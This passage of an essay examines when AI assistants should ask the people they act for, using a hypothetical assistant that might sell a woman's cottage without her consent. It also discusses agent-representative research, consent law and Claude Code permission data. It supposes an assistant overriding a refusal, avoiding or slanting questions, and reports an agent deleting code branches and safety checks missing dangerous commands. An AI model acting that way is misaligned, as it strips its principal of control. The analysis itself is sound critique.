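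But somebody has to choose *v*, and the assistant might ask pointless questions if each one added to its score. The greatest weakness is that the assistant gets *v* for asking, even if it ignores the answer. At *p* = 0.99, it could call Ana, get *v*, hear her say no and sell the cottage anyway, because selling would still be worth about 52 more than keeping it.

To prevent this, the assistant would have to count a penalty for overruling Ana. The penalty would have to be more than 52 at *p* = 0.99 and at least 100 for a perfect predictor. It would have to rise again if a richer buyer arrived and a wanted sale was worth 1,000. With any fixed penalty, the assistant would therefore override Ana's refusal if a wanted sale was worth enough.

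### Treating "no" as a constraint

The assistant could instead exclude any action that Ana has refused and maximise expected value among the rest. Her "no" would then stop the sale whatever the price and however confident the assistant was. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a related proposal by Nayebi (2025), which ranks an agent's objectives so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent meets certain standards of correctability without having to be uncertain about what people want.

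This constraint lowers expected value only slightly by the assistant's own estimate. At *p* = 0.99, selling without calling Ana has an expected value of 97, while calling her and always obeying has an expected value of 93.95, because she will sometimes refuse a sale she wants. The difference is about 3, and it would be only 5 even for a perfect predictor.

However, that difference gives the assistant a reason not to call. If only a "no" can stop the sale, the assistant does better by avoiding one. The rule would have to forbid selling without a "yes", and then Ana loses good sales when her phone is off. An assistant that needs a "yes" also has a reason to word the question favourably or to wait until her brother has left the table, so the rule would have to cover how and when it asks.

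An absolute rule also needs a definition of a refusal. Milli and colleagues remark that a self-driving car should give up control to its owner when she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Similarly, the assistant has to judge whether Ana is holding the phone and whether "not now" means no. It can use probabilities to decide whether she refused, but if she did, it may not sell on the ground that she probably wanted to.

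### Giving up the fixed preference

Both of these changes still treat *p* as the probability that Ana wants to sell, although on the constitutive view there may be no fact about whether she wants to sell before she decides. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. Like Lichtenstein and Slovic, they think that people construct preferences, and they add that a single scale of value can't fully represent what people care about. They accept such a scale for narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a journey.

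A different standard proposed for general-purpose assistants is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, and it needs good grounds to apply her preferences from one setting to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It also respects other people's values and may refuse to help her harm them.

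If Ana has no settled preference about the cottage, the 99% can only be a forecast of what she would decide. Her "no" is then a decision that the model failed to predict. It can't be a 5% error in reporting a preference, because she had none to report. A good assistant would accept her decision, perhaps after checking that she understood the offer.

This is the most convincing of the three changes for large decisions, because it removes the assumption that made Ana's refusal look like noise. It is also the least precise, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a formula for when to ask and say that society will have to decide what a good assistant does. Ana may also have had a settled wish to sell for months, in which case her "no" could be a slip, and an assistant would need another principle to explain why it should obey.

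One proposal is to train assistants on people's judgements about how a good assistant behaves, which developers already do to some extent. The result would depend on whose judgements the developers collected. If most of those people admired an assistant that closed a good deal without disturbing its owner at dinner, training on their judgements could produce one that sells Ana's cottage without calling her.

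## AI agents that act for people who can be reached

Some AI systems already give opinions, send messages and run commands for people who are easy to reach. Their developers mainly argue that people have too little time and attention to answer every question themselves, and don't claim that the systems predict people's choices perfectly.

### Habermolt's absent participants

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe their public website Habermolt, where AI agents debate questions for their users and try to agree on a joint statement. An agent interviews each new user and keeps notes on her views. If she wants to join a debate, the agent interviews her about that topic and then writes a short opinion for her. The agent can also join debates by itself. At an interval she has set, it looks through the open debates, picks those for which it judges its notes sufficient, and writes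 her opinion from the notes, possibly without her knowing that the debate exists.

The agents can also propose joint statements, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email shows each user a recent action their agent took that may have misrepresented them.

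Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with higher scores for more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users may have agreed with each other, so these figures don't show how often the agents were wrong. But they suggest that the agents often wrote what a language model would write without notes about the user, as digital twins tend to. If so, the agents were bad at determining whether their notes were sufficient.

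Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. When a user corrects an opinion, the site can't tell whether the agent misrepresented her or she has changed her mind. The correction affects only what the agent writes from then on. If Ana's agent had supported a tax on second homes in five debates, she would have to find and correct each opinion herself.

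In a debate, people are supposed to change their minds by hearing each other's reasons. Low and colleagues acknowledge that on Habermolt the agents do most of this for the users. Ana might reconsider her view after reading the winning statement, but she wouldn't have had to defend her view to anyone first.

### The same outcome without the person

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a test for agents like these. A "digital representative" passes if the group reaches an equivalent outcome with the agent as it would have reached with the person. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words. The researchers compare two averages:

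- the expected payoff when the person takes part
- the expected payoff when the agent takes part instead

The payoff measures how much participants favour the final outcome. An agent's score is the largest gap between the two averages across the decision procedures it has to work with, so a lower score is better.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this with data from an earlier British study, in which groups of three to five people wrote opinions on political questions. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms, giving each model the question, the draft and the participant's written opinion. When trained models replaced one or all of the participants at this step, the estimated payoff fell little or not at all, whereas untrained models lowered it significantly.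 But a language model estimated the payoffs, and the participants never rated the new statements.

Replacing a single participant also changed the final statement only modestly, even with a weak model, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. An agent can therefore do well when its principal has little influence. If Ana and four neighbours vote on a new fence and all four neighbours vote against it, an agent could vote either way in Ana's name without changing the result. The full definition guards against this by requiring equivalent outcomes under a range of procedures, but the experiment used only one.

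If Ana is the only person deciding, the test only checks whether the agent reaches the outcome she would have chosen. An assistant that correctly predicted her answer and sold the cottage would pass. The test therefore covers what she would choose if asked, but not whether she has made up her mind or given permission. Jarrett and colleagues don't claim that it does more. They built their representatives for simulations, not to replace human accountability, and they say the best evidence of representation is people's own endorsement.

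### Speaking for someone and committing them

In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) describe what they call twin agents, which pass on the knowledge and views of an absent colleague. They argue that a twin agent should never impersonate the colleague or commit actions on her behalf. They base this on design discussions, not experiments.

Even a twin that can't act may mislead people. Suppose Ana's twin tells a colleague that she opposes his plan, and he is surprised. The twin may lack information about her, the language model may have made something up, or he may not know what she thinks. He can't tell which without asking her. Andersson and Elmqvist therefore want twins to show which statements come from something the person wrote and which are inferences, and to give colleagues an easy way to ask the person when they have doubts.

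*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) proposes letting a model of a person, called a twin, act for her within limits. It distinguishes the twin's authority, which is what it may do in her name, from its autonomy, which is how far it can act without being told to. A twin that drafts replies unprompted but can't send them has a lot of autonomy and little authority, while one that may sign contracts, but only when instructed, has a lot of authority and little autonomy.

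Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical designer, Maya, whose AI twin answers emails, attends minor meetings and agrees to deadlines she would have questioned. They argue that a twin with permission to draft emails should need separate authorisation to accept contracts. They use the term "authorization gap" for cases where a twin stays within a broad permission but does something the person wouldn't have endorsed in that situation.

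Both proposals would stop Ana's assistant from selling the cottage tonight. The ban, which is stricter, would also stop it from hiring a plumber for a burst pipe, even if she had told it to handle repairs. Separate authorisations are therefore more practical for an assistant. The ban makes more sense for a twin that writes in its principal's style, because a colleague could easily mistake the twin's promises for the principal's.

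Limiting what an agent may do doesn't help when other people rely on its prediction instead of asking the person. In another case from Bonagiri and colleagues, a clinic uses a model of Diego, a patient, to plan his treatment for depression. The model predicts that involving his family would help, but Diego says it would be harmful. The model can't act, but his therapist may believe its prediction and treat his disagreement as a symptom. Bonagiri and colleagues want such simulations to supplement people's participation without replacing it.

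### What counts as a yes in law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person consents to the use of her data by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, add that consent has to cover each purpose and that people can withdraw it at any time. A forecast that Ana would agree, however accurate, therefore isn't consent under the GDPR. But the regulation allows organisations to use data on other legal grounds, and it doesn't govern who may sell her cottage.

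Even real consent to the use of data may not cover what a system later produces. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who agrees to let his recordings be used for audiobooks. The resulting model could also generate a political endorsement in his voice. Similarly, Ana may have let the assistant read her messages without agreeing that it could use them to decide what to sell.

Agency law governs when one person can bind another. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act, based on what she has communicated to him. If Ana had told an estate agent to sell her property, he could infer that she also wanted him to order the usual surveys. But a forecast of her wishes based on her messages to her sister doesn't obviously meet this condition, because she wasn't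 communicating with the agent.

The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so these rules apply to Ana's assistant only by analogy. A court might still hold her to a sale she never approved if she gave the software the means to make it and the buyer relied on its message. Whether she is bound to the buyer is therefore a separate question from whether the assistant had her permission.

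If a human agent exceeds his authority, the principal can ratify what he did by approving it afterwards, and it then has the same effect as if he had been authorised. Her approval normally binds her only if she knows the important facts, and it can come too late, for example after the buyer has withdrawn. Ratification could validate some sales that an assistant made while Ana was unreachable, but the decision is still hers, and a prediction that she would ratify a sale doesn't ratify it. An agent that acts first also puts the buyer at risk, because the buyer may have cancelled other viewings by the time Ana refuses.

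### When coding agents ask

Developers give their models rules about when to ask. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This broadly follows the value-of-information rule. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells agents to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, including which side effects are acceptable. Such rules don't always work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate versions of a project's code kept on a server.

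The best published figures on how often agents ask are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code had stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. The last column of the table below compares the most common reasons with the purposes of calling Ana.

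| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Getting the user to decide |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Learning facts about the task |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Finding out what the user wants |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Getting the means to continue |
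| To get approval before acting | 11% | Getting permission |

Claude's most common reason for stopping to ask was to let the user decide something, and a better prediction of her answer wouldn't let her decide. Anthropic cautions that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

Claude Code's default settings at the time also required users to approve each action, but many turned this off. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every action to watching for problems. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise a program whose work can be undone, but it wouldn't help Ana much if she saw a contract only after it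 was signed.

### Approving by habit

The strongest practical objection to asking is that people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But it makes matching people's answers a poor test of an automatic approver, because a program that always answered "yes" would match 97% of them without ever stopping anything.

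Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

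Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, and people might take more care with their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming things and that auto mode is better than constant requests. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent evidence about its defences against attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

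In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People who never chose a setting now have auto mode. They can switch it off but, like the members of Scanlon's gym, may never make that choice.

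Anthropic explains that auto mode's check treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to fix it. This is closer to interpreting real consent than to predicting it. But when the check let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's words as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake if it took "I wish someone would take this place off my hands" as permission to sell.

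The experiment gives a good reason to use automated checks against dangerous commands, but much less reason to let them approve a sale. Almost nobody wants an agent to leak their passwords, so a check can recognise that danger without knowing much about the user. But selling Ana's cottage for a fair price to an honest buyer is wrong only if she doesn't want to sell or hasn't agreed to it.

A "yes" given out of habit also achieves less. If Ana taps "approve" without reading, her answer is poor evidence of what she wants, and she hasn't thought about the question. Her tap may still count as permission, but only as clicking through a contract does. Asking her more often would then protect the assistant from complaints without giving her more control.

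### Asking about less

One compromise is for agents to predict what people want in routine matters and ask them about anything important or unsettled. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts that considered something similar. They expect that asking for consent to every step would fail, as it has with cookie banners. They describe a possible agent that learns what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. They do not say how large a departure should be before the agent asks.

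That rule would fail in Ana's case, because the model predicts that she will sell the cottage. An agent has good reason to ask about a surprising choice, but it shouldn't skip asking just because a choice is predictable. The rule also has to account for how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo the result. Jenkins and colleagues suggest stronger protection for sensitive decisions, such as making users prove who they are instead of just pressing "yes", or having the software block some actions until the user responds.

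A rough calculation shows how much the compromise of asking only about important matters might help. Suppose Ana's assistant plans some important actions that she would refuse if she thought about them. If it asks her about everything and she notices as few of the bad requests as Anthropic's tired testers did, she stops 5% of them. If it asks only about important matters, recognises 89% of them, and she notices 17% of the bad requests, as the testers did at the start, she stops about 15% (0.89 × 0.17). If she gives the rarer questions real thought and notices 80%, she stops about 71%.

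Sorting the questions well is therefore enough only if people pay attention to those that remain. The form of the questions may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them and 3% of its requests for permission. The difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand than with a single command, although users may have rejected so many plans because the plans were often poor. "Sell the cottage for £240,000 tonight?" is a better question than "Send this email?", even if the email accepts the offer.

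The assistant also has to recognise which matters are unsettled. It could reword the question and check whether its forecast changes, but Habermolt gives a reason not to rely on an agent's own estimate of how well it knows someone. Standing instructions from Ana would reduce this problem, but they can't cover everything, so an assistant that isn't sure whether an instruction applies should ask her.

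Small decisions can also add up. Maya's twin might soften one objection in an email without doing any harm, but after a year of this her colleagues could come to think she never objects. No single email would have seemed important enough to ask about. An assistant could ask about the pattern instead, for example: "I've turned down your brother's last three invitations because you were busy. Should I keep doing that?"
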